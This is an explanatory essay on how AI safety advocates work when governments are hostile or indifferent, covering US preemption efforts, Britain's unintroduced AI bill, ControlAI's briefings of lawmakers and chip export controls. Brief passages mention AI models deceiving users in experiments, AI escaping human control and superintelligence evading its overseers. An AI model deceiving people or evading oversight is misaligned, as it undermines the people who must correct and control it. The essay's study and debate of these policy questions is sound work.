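# How AI safety advocates work when governments are hostile or indifferent

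## How governments turned away from AI safety, and the choices that leaves

AI safety policy covers laws, institutions and international agreements meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People might use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with an engineered pathogen, or humans might lose control of AI systems. Several governments took up the subject in 2023. By 2025 some had dropped it and others had begun to oppose it. Its advocates work mostly in think tanks, research institutes and campaign groups. They can't pass laws, so they depend on officials and legislators, who are now often hostile (they block or override safety rules) or indifferent (they don't object to such rules but give them no time, money or effort).

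Advocates' demands range from mild to drastic. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for compulsory outside audits, control over access to large amounts of computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, and more public money for safety research. A more recent list, *Radical Optionality*, starts with steps that would place little burden on developers, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protection. ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, goes much further. It campaigns for binding regulation aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, as Alfour (2026) describes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*.

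Advocates think regulation is urgent because they believe there may be no chance to impose rules once superintelligence exists. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects disaster if AI development stays on its present course, told TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State, that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to do so safely. He put the median estimate among surveyed AI researchers at about a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone, though this figure is rough because answers to such surveys depend on how the question is worded. Many informed people disagree, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, whom TVW also quotes. He has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because people will get all their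 information through it. Other sceptics think that warnings of catastrophe could lead to rules that favour the largest firms.

### From Bletchley to the preemption order

Political interest peaked in November 2023, when the British government under Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak's government also set up an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests the most capable models, and other countries copied it. US President Biden had just signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models.

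In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That February, the summit series that began at Bletchley met in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on AI policy, treats the contrast between the Bletchley and Paris summits as perhaps the best illustration of how far governments' interest had shifted. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. Later in the year, the US Commerce Department renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes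 as a pivot away from "safety".

The new names are weaker evidence of a retreat than they seem. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, and that developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing continued, but it was described in terms of national security and done on a small budget. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that CAISI was allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

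The US government turned hostile to binding rules on AI. With no federal law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), some states began to write their own, and California enacted a safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. Opponents in Congress tried to stop the states through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They failed at least twice, once with a plan to tie federal funds to a state's agreement not to enforce its AI laws. Soon after the latest failure, the president signed an executive order against state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

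His order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could not itself strike down a state law. It worked by pressure instead:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
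- Other agencies were to consider putting similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and government purchasing from the planned bill, but not those on catastrophic risk.

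The White House published the draft on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when a third party breaks the law with their models. It also asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Together, these requests would leave frontier developers with no dedicated regulator at the state or federal level. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, similarly interprets the text to mean that the administration would prefer Congress to forbid such state rules and not write its own. The framework is not binding, and CSET thought Congress unlikely to pass it as written. The framework's only recommendation on frontier risks is that national security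 agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the models and plan for the dangers.

European governments also became less supportive of AI safety, though the shift was less sharp. The European Union passed its AI Act, but Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* judged that the effort had used up much political goodwill, and accused the French government of making interference with safety work a priority. The article considered Britain an exception because the new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

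### Britain's missing bill

That judgement holds for money and research but not for legislation. In July 2024 Labour's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for Parliament, promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models; Edwards and Bond give the wording in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. No bill followed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention one. *King's Speech 2026* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, and *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the privacy professionals' body IAPP, both call the absence conspicuous. The 2026 speech instead offered "sandboxes", schemes in which companies try out AI products in real settings under controlled conditions and, as Figueiredo (2026) notes in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, with fewer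 safeguards.

Unlike Vance, British ministers had not denounced AI safety. They paid for the best-funded institute of its kind, and the package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £165 million for work on AI and biological threats. But they had not given AI rules parliamentary time or decided what the rules should be. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that as late as October 2026 the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

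Seven weeks later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Asked about a domestic bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The bill still had no timetable more than two years after it was promised, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

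### Four reasons for an unreceptive policymaker

Vance in Paris and the ministers who never found time for a bill were unreceptive in different ways. The difference matters because an effort that would persuade one policymaker is often wasted on another.

Some politicians have not heard the argument for AI safety, and briefing them can win support quickly. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and Alfour reports that 112 of them had backed its campaign by February 2026. The count is the group's own, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be easier to persuade than those who don't. Even so, the result suggests that not everyone in politics had already heard the case and made up their mind. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* adds that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil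 society did.

Others, such as LeCun outside government, have heard the argument and think it is wrong. The White House order rests on the belief that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with adversaries. Repeating the briefing won't persuade people who hold these views. An advocate can bring new evidence on the point in dispute, such as whether a model can escape its controls or whether a reporting rule would slow anyone down. Or the advocate can propose a measure that would be worth having even if the fear of catastrophe is mistaken. If neither works, the remaining option is to bypass the person through a state legislature or an election.

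A third group of policymakers accepts the argument but ranks the issue below hospitals, prices and immigration. The obstacle is salience, which is how much an issue affects the choices of voters or politicians, regardless of which side they take. A poll in which most people approve of AI regulation doesn't measure its salience. To move these policymakers, advocates have to raise the issue's salience or attach their proposal to something the policymakers already rank high. Raising salience may mean talking about something other than catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised people most, while existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group.

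Finally, a policymaker may agree with safety advocates and care about the issue, but keep quiet for fear of an attack from the party leadership, a well-funded opponent, or a reputation for being against growth. Political cover helps such a policymaker, whether it comes from respected allies in the same party, evidence that local voters approve, or money to answer hostile advertising. More facts about AI don't help, because the policymaker is already convinced.

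All of these can exist inside one government, as Britain's record suggests. Well over a hundred lawmakers there endorsed a campaign for binding rules, but no bill appeared, because briefings mostly persuade lawmakers other than the ministers who decide how Parliament spends its time.

### Leicht's diagnosis

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, set out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* why the old methods had stopped working. In 2023, he argues, politicians knew they understood little about AI and wanted someone to explain it. Few people could, and many of those who could were worried, so ministers who asked for an explanation also heard warnings. He traces both the British institute and the Bletchley summit to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates.

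AI safety experts can no longer brief politicians as neutral advisers, for two reasons. Politicians have formed their own opinions, and Leicht thinks they now believe they know more than they do, so few still want a neutral explanation. The experts have also become known for the positions they took. Anyone can look up which side an adviser took over SB 1047, a contentious California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a Republican's aide who does so will find that AI safety looks like something the Biden administration wanted. A safety briefing then becomes ordinary lobbying, which requires leverage.

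Leicht looked for political leverage in three places. The first was public support, which was broad but shallow. People approve of safety rules when pollsters ask, but don't mention AI safety when they list what matters to them, and advocates of acceleration can appeal to the popularity of growth and of cutting bureaucracy. The second was the political parties, but neither had adopted the cause. It was associated closely enough with the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but they neither campaigned on it nor did much to defend it. The third was what commentators call "Secret Congress", the bipartisan lawmaking that happens out of public view. It works only for measures with few drawbacks, because serious drawbacks give someone a reason to publicize a measure for political advantage. Much of the safety agenda has serious drawbacks, mostly political ones, because it conflicts with deregulation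 and looks like a handicap in the race with China.

He doubted that time would solve this. The accident at Three Mile Island turned American politics against nuclear power, but AI might have no comparable accident before something goes very badly wrong. He also warned advocates against merely changing labels and against seeking quick legislative wins that would damage their reputation.

Parts of that diagnosis are now out of date, starting with salience. By 2026, Leicht's *Seductive Salience* took for granted that AI would become a major political issue. His complaint was now that the public would attach its existing resentments to AI, and that policy would then follow the mood of the moment. His example is the defeat of the moratoria on state AI laws. The opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and they could agree to block the moratoria without agreeing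 on an alternative. AI now carries political weight, but it is much less clear that catastrophic risk does.

AI safety is less closely tied to a single party than it was. On the left of the Democratic Party, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez began arguing for a pause on AI. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley became a critic of the AI companies, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to stop an earlier moratorium, drafted a bill imposing a duty of care on developers. These positions don't amount to a party platform, and Leicht rates the chances of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposals as "basically nil".

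A few measures also proved politically easier. CSET thought both parties might support giving agencies the technical capacity to assess frontier AI. The Trump administration moved from its early hands-off position towards a more active role in testing models, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and in September 2026 it added a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Binding limits are harder to secure. That same month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

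Leicht's claim about expert briefings needs the most care. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July 2026. By the end of November he had read a letter from the AI Security Institute and spoken to the heads of two AI companies, and he was calling the moment a tipping point. The expert briefing worked on a head of government, but the experts were the state's own, and the briefing came within days of a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, that had crippled the department that pays Britain's benefits and pensions. The attack is also a counterexample to Leicht's most pessimistic thought, because it moved a prime minister despite falling far short of a catastrophe.

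### Whittlestone's three paths

Whittlestone asks what good work looks like while governments are uninterested, and gives three answers.

The first approach is to raise interest, either by persuading decision-makers directly or by persuading the public to put pressure on them. This assumes that important groups would care more if they had better arguments or information, an assumption she calls reasonable but limited. The approach suits people who have not heard the case for AI safety or who give it low priority. It includes private briefings, public movements and much election spending, although election spending also works through fear, by changing the political consequences of voting for safety.

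The second path is to accept the government's level of interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce AI risk while also serving a goal the government already has. Whittlestone's examples are support for protective technology, such as AI-assisted vaccine development, which appeals to a ministry of growth; better official monitoring of AI capabilities, which is useful to anyone concerned with innovation or defence; and preparation for crises such as an AI-driven attack on power or water systems. She insists that the second benefit be real rather than a pretext for a safety measure. Coalitions with groups that want AI regulated for their own reasons work in the same way, except that the shared measure serves an ally's goal instead of the government's.

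The third choice is to prepare for governments' interest to return. A policy window is a short period in which a politically impossible change becomes possible. A new government, a startling new capability or a public failure of AI might each open one. Whittlestone wants advocates to draft regulation that has no chance today, so that it is ready when a window opens. A student makes the same case for emergency powers in a column in The Progressive. California requires companies to report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days, but no public body has the authority to shut down a dangerous system.

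She recommends pursuing all three at once and dividing them among organisations, because no single group could manage them all. Her plan suits an indifferent government better than a hostile one. An indifferent minister will usually adopt a useful measure if someone else has done the work. A hostile government, such as one that sues states over their AI laws, has its own view and the means to enforce it, so advocates have turned to places it does not fully control, especially state legislatures.

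## Briefing lawmakers one by one

Direct briefing is probably the simplest strategy for advocates. They ask a legislator for a meeting, explain the risk in person and end with a specific request. This is called an inside strategy because it works through officials and legislators instead of public pressure. The best-documented example is ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians, which began in late 2024.

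### The email, the meeting and the request

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, gave most of the British briefings. At first she approached parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to members she had no connection with, offered a 45-minute briefing, and wrote again if they didn't answer. This worked better than she expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that nobody got angry about the reminders and some members thanked her for them.

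Members had few other ways to learn about the subject. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Several told her that the people who came to see them about AI were usually from technology companies and described its benefits.

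Before a meeting, she reads what the member has said in Parliament about AI. She opens with a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and hands over the list of signatories. Members who see that the people building AI have given this warning want to know why, instead of expecting an unknown campaigner to prove that AI could kill everyone. Some members suspect that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

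She leaves out most technical detail because members who support the campaign will have to defend their support to constituents and colleagues without her help. She explains that developers train an AI system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they don't fully understand what they have made, and that some models have deceived their users in experiments. She argues that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe before the public uses them, as engineers do for a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft.

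She then asks the member to sign a public statement that repeats the 2023 warning, distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, and says Britain can manage the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". García Martínez treats a signature as better evidence than praise, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it. ControlAI kept the word, consistent with its general view that advocates should be blunt.

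Signatories to the statement commit to less than ControlAI's supporters sometimes suggest. They report what others have said about extinction and ask the Labour government to keep its party's promise. Signing does not commit them to supporting a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI later sought.

At the end of the meeting, García Martínez asks which colleagues might be interested and sometimes requests an introduction. She now brings up practical next steps much earlier, because one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what a single member could do. Supporters have since asked questions in committee, written newspaper articles and spoken in debates.

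### How the list of supporters grew

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed, which implies roughly 25 names. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* breaks these down into 126 given to parliamentarians themselves and 14 given to their staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. By then the number of supporters had passed 100, and it reached 125 in early May.

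In her account, the first 10 supporters were the hardest to win, because no member wanted to be alone. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing at a time. After 40 to 50 had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and members were more willing to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list.

Some of the campaign's numbers fit the idea that support passed from colleague to colleague. The share of newly briefed politicians who signed rose from a third to almost half. Even at that higher rate, 140 briefings would yield only about 70 signatures. ControlAI had 112 by February, so many supporters must have signed without an introductory briefing. But García Martínez also credits outside events, including a scandal over AI-generated sexual images, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the list.

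The campaign added about ten names a month between May 2025 and February 2026, but only 13 in total over the next three months. The staff may have turned to other work or run out of easy recruits. A tipping point at 40 to 50 names is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one organisation's impression of one campaign.

### Comparison with eight other campaigns

The most detailed assessment of the campaign appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that sought pledges of support, mostly from politicians. Five were about climate or the environment, and the other three were about a referendum on leaving the European Union, Palestinian rights and international development. They estimated how many people had signed for each campaign, how long that took, how many staff worked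 on it and what advantages it started with.

A comparison with other campaigns found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or about 31 for each full-time parliamentary advocate. Only two of the other campaigns recruited at a similar speed, and both had far more help. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for the EU referendum, had well-connected Labour figures in charge and signed up Boris Johnson within ten days. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate law, had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, no famous supporters and an issue that few politicians had heard of. The comparison was also demanding because it used well-known and relatively successful campaigns.

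There are still reasons to be wary of the result. Both authors, who conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this connection. They date the campaign from December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024. Counting from September cuts the rate to about 75 parliamentarians a year, or 25 per advocate.

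A larger problem is that the totals count different kinds of lawmakers. Only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters are MPs. About 46 others sit in the unelected House of Lords, and 32 belong to the devolved legislatures and don't vote on bills at Westminster. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask totals consist entirely of MPs, so the last column below recalculates the rates counting only MPs.

| Campaign | Who signed | Period | Signatories a year | MPs a year |
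|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour, a small and mostly voluntary group, and much more slowly than the other two. The claim about efficiency is also doubtful. lgonza and the co-author estimate that Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary advocates, or 22 to 45 signatories per advocate a year, a range that includes ControlAI's 31.

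These campaigns asked for different things. Big Ask supporters signed an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that is easy for an MP to sign, while Zero Hour asked for support for a specific bill. Climate was also a familiar subject, unlike extinction from AI. ControlAI's record looks good for a new group with a strange message, but it isn't exceptional. The comparison also can't show whether the method works or ControlAI's staff are just good at it, as the paper acknowledges.

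### What the signatures led to

ControlAI hopes that members who sign will go on to speak publicly, then act in Parliament, and eventually change the law. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before.

In the comments under Alfour's essay, a critic looked up five MPs picked at random from the list, a tiny sample. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or only comments on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. The critic also noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots, so a few dozen MPs may be willing to sign almost anything critical of AI. Someone on ControlAI's side replied that the signatures prove a narrower point, that the experts who thought politicians would refuse to discuss extinction were wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't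 answer the critic's doubt about how much the signatories care.

Some lawmakers clearly do care. lgonza and the co-author count 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of the briefings. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that touched on superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium. The following month a peer argued for one in the press (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). The critic was unimpressed by the debates, because the Lords discuss five to ten subjects every working day and have little power. Some of these members might have spoken up without a briefing, since AI was getting so much news coverage.

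The first attempt to change the law came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a government cyber security bill with ControlAI's help. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment, New Clause 12, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives its full text. The clause would have let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre, or AI systems running in one, during an emergency. This power would have applied only if an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and the result threatened catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown and hold regular exercises. The clause mentioned superintelligence only in a list of possible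 causes of an emergency, on which the government would have had to report every six months.

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three amendments, all of which failed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that New Clause 12 was not among them, and the bill went to the Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" there, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, but the government rejected the idea.

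Sobel tried again on 8 September with his own bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, defined as AI able to damage national security by neutralising or evading the human authorities responsible for it. It would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The letter is a better measure of support than the original list because its signatories backed something the government opposes.

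But MPs' own bills rarely become law without government help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, the first full debate on a bill. Parliament had scheduled that debate for 13 November.

ControlAI has had much less access to ministers than to ordinary lawmakers. In official records from late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI did, however, brief the prime minister's office and give it a draft bill.

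### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI now uses the same method elsewhere. In March 2026 its founder reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries (Andrea, 2026). In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the combined number had grown from about 50 to over 100 in two months. By May the Canadian employee alone had met 100 lawmakers. The Canadian Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk, which ControlAI attributes to its work. ControlAI's founder and several other safety advocates testified at them.

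In the United States, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. These are counts of meetings, not of people who took a position, so they show little more than that advocates can get meetings this way in other countries.

ControlAI has also given a draft bill to the offices of American lawmakers in both parties. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee.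 Because they differ so much from ControlAI's draft, they are weak evidence that its briefings influenced Congress.

### The Center for AI Policy

Others had briefed Congress before ControlAI did. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, which he described later that year in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He found many of them willing to listen, when few offices had a settled view on the subject.

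The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to use that openness to get laws passed. It wrote a model bill under which developers of the most advanced AI would need a licence, independent auditors would test their systems, and the government would have emergency powers. It knew Congress was unlikely to pass this soon, so it also drafted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cyber security and safety planning. In about two years it held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff. It also ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill and organised an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous AI behaviour to politicians.

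CAIP's staff met the same lack of knowledge that García Martínez found in London. She quotes CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, who writes online as Mass_Driver. He recalled that at least five offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and that one official asked for material explaining what a data centre is. He estimated that a typical congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

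CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee who later tried to assess its impact admitted that nobody really knew what it was. The clearest results were small, and none of them brought a licensing system closer to a vote. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers. CAIP also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

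The same former employee put part of the blame on CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and its leaders disagreed about direction. Two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

Funders also had general doubts. Some worried that a weak group would use up the little time congressional staff had for AI safety, leaving less for better groups. CAIP's defenders replied that a good meeting makes people more interested, and pointed to a congressman who attended CAIP's demonstration and later went to other groups' events. Funders also feared that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. The former employee agreed the risk was real but thought funders' standards were too high. This complaint was part of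 a longer argument over whether to fund research or advocacy. One funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed CAIP more than once.

ControlAI's list of named supporters may avoid part of this problem, because donors can count the names. CAIP's edits to draft bills may have done as much for safety, or more, but they were hard for outsiders to see and even harder to value.

### What research on lobbying suggests

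Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks odd if the aim is to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by the fact that a legislator has to divide limited staff time among several causes. Suppose she cares about both housing and AI. If a group gives her research, draft text and political intelligence on AI, each hour her office spends on AI achieves more. She will probably then do more about AI, even though she cares about it no more than before. In this model lobbying adds to a legislator's own effort, like a matching grant, so it achieves nothing with one who won't make any effort.

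Hall and Deardorff's model fits ControlAI's work with Sobel well. He wanted to act, and ControlAI did the drafting that an MP with a handful of staff would struggle to do. CAIP gave the same kind of help when it edited bills. The model fits the introductory briefings less well because they are meant to win new allies. It takes legislators' preferences as given, so it doesn't rule out that briefings can change them. Under the model, though, a reasonable measure of the campaign is the number of members who now spend their own time on the subject, which is much smaller than 125.

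Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, where individual members have considerable influence over legislation. In Britain, ministers control most of Parliament's time, so even a backbencher with unlimited help usually can't pass a bill that the government opposes.

Briefing lawmakers may take years to change the law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 randomly selected issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. After four years, policy on roughly six in ten had not changed. Money was a surprisingly weak predictor of which side won a particular dispute, partly because existing policy already reflected earlier contests that powerful groups had won. When policy did change, the change was often large.

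This is mildly encouraging for a small group facing a rich industry, though less so for one that wants to overturn the status quo. It also makes the lack of a law weak evidence against CAIP or ControlAI. CAIP lasted about two years, and ControlAI's British campaign has run only slightly longer. The Big Ask had a climate bill in the government's programme 18 months after its launch, but that was unusually fast, and its public campaign was far bigger than ControlAI's.

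## Tying safety measures to goals a government already has

Advocates use briefings to try to change what politicians care about. On Whittlestone's second path, they instead look for measures that reduce AI risk and also give the government something it already wants, usually security, economic growth or an advantage over a rival. Her three examples differ in what each side gets.

### What the government gets and what safety gets

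Defensive technology limits the harm a dangerous model could do. AI-assisted vaccine development, for example, gives the government new medicines and a stronger biotechnology industry, and it better protects the public if someone uses AI to design a pathogen. Supporters call this approach "defensive accelerationism". Politicians find it easier to speed up a useful technology than to slow down a profitable one, and the British government already funds work on AI and biological threats. But the approach doesn't require AI developers to change anything, and a vaccine doesn't help against an AI system that escapes human control.

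Officials who test the most capable models learn early what the technology can do. That helps a ministry decide what to invest in and an intelligence agency work out what an adversary could do with the same model. Safety advocates get a public body that can notice dangerous abilities and warn ministers. But a developer can still release a model that did badly in the tests unless a separate law forbids it.

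Crisis preparedness appeals to ministers because voters blame them when the power or water fails, whatever the cause. Whittlestone argues that AI could soon make attacks on such systems far more frequent and severe, and that preparing for them would also help governments spot early signs of something worse. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen members of the US House of Representatives, took up a version of this idea in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. Advocates can also do this kind of planning themselves. It reduces the damage from an incident but does little to prevent one, and it would help least in a catastrophe from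 which nobody could recover.

None of these measures limits what a frontier developer may build. That is a large part of why governments accept them.

### Would it be worth doing anyway?

Whittlestone's condition that the second benefit be real suggests a test: would the measure still be worth adopting if the safety argument were removed?

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of American bills, describes a proposal for government and companies to use defensive AI to detect intruders in computer networks and repair weaknesses. The proposal also includes training for local governments and the operators of essential services. A senator who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still vote for this, because criminals and foreign states already attack these networks.

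The other is the Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development. If superintelligence posed no danger, a government that wants growth and a lead over China would give up both for nothing. The bill therefore fails the test, though it may still be a good bill. Its supporters have to persuade people that the danger is real, since no other goal of this administration would justify a pause.

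Many bills pass only in part. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican congressman introduced in June 2026, would make developers report AI incidents, including cybersecurity ones. Any government worried about hacking could use those reports. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", which makes little sense to someone who doesn't believe in such risks. An advocate can honestly argue for the reporting rule on security grounds but needs the safety argument for the emergency power.

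A measure can easily pass the test and do almost nothing for safety, so advocates also have to ask whether they would want the measure if safety were its only benefit. Whether it is honest to mention only the benefit that the listener likes is a separate ethical question.

### Two reasons to control chips

Export controls on AI chips are the biggest real-world example of this strategy. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia. A few companies in the United States and allied countries make the most advanced tools for manufacturing these chips. The governments of these countries can therefore restrict who gets the chips and who can make them.

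The security case is that China could use the chips for military targeting, mass surveillance and cyberattacks. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compares chip exports to arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. His bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would apply a similar review to chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025).

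The safety argument for export controls doesn't depend on China being an enemy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines a group of countries that agree on safety rules for AI. If another country set itself up as a "compute haven" where developers could escape the rules, the group could refuse to sell it advanced chips. Keeping export controls in place today preserves that option. Technology that reports a chip's location could also help the group check that its members were following the rules. And controls might widen the American lead, giving American developers more time for safety work if they chose to use it that way.

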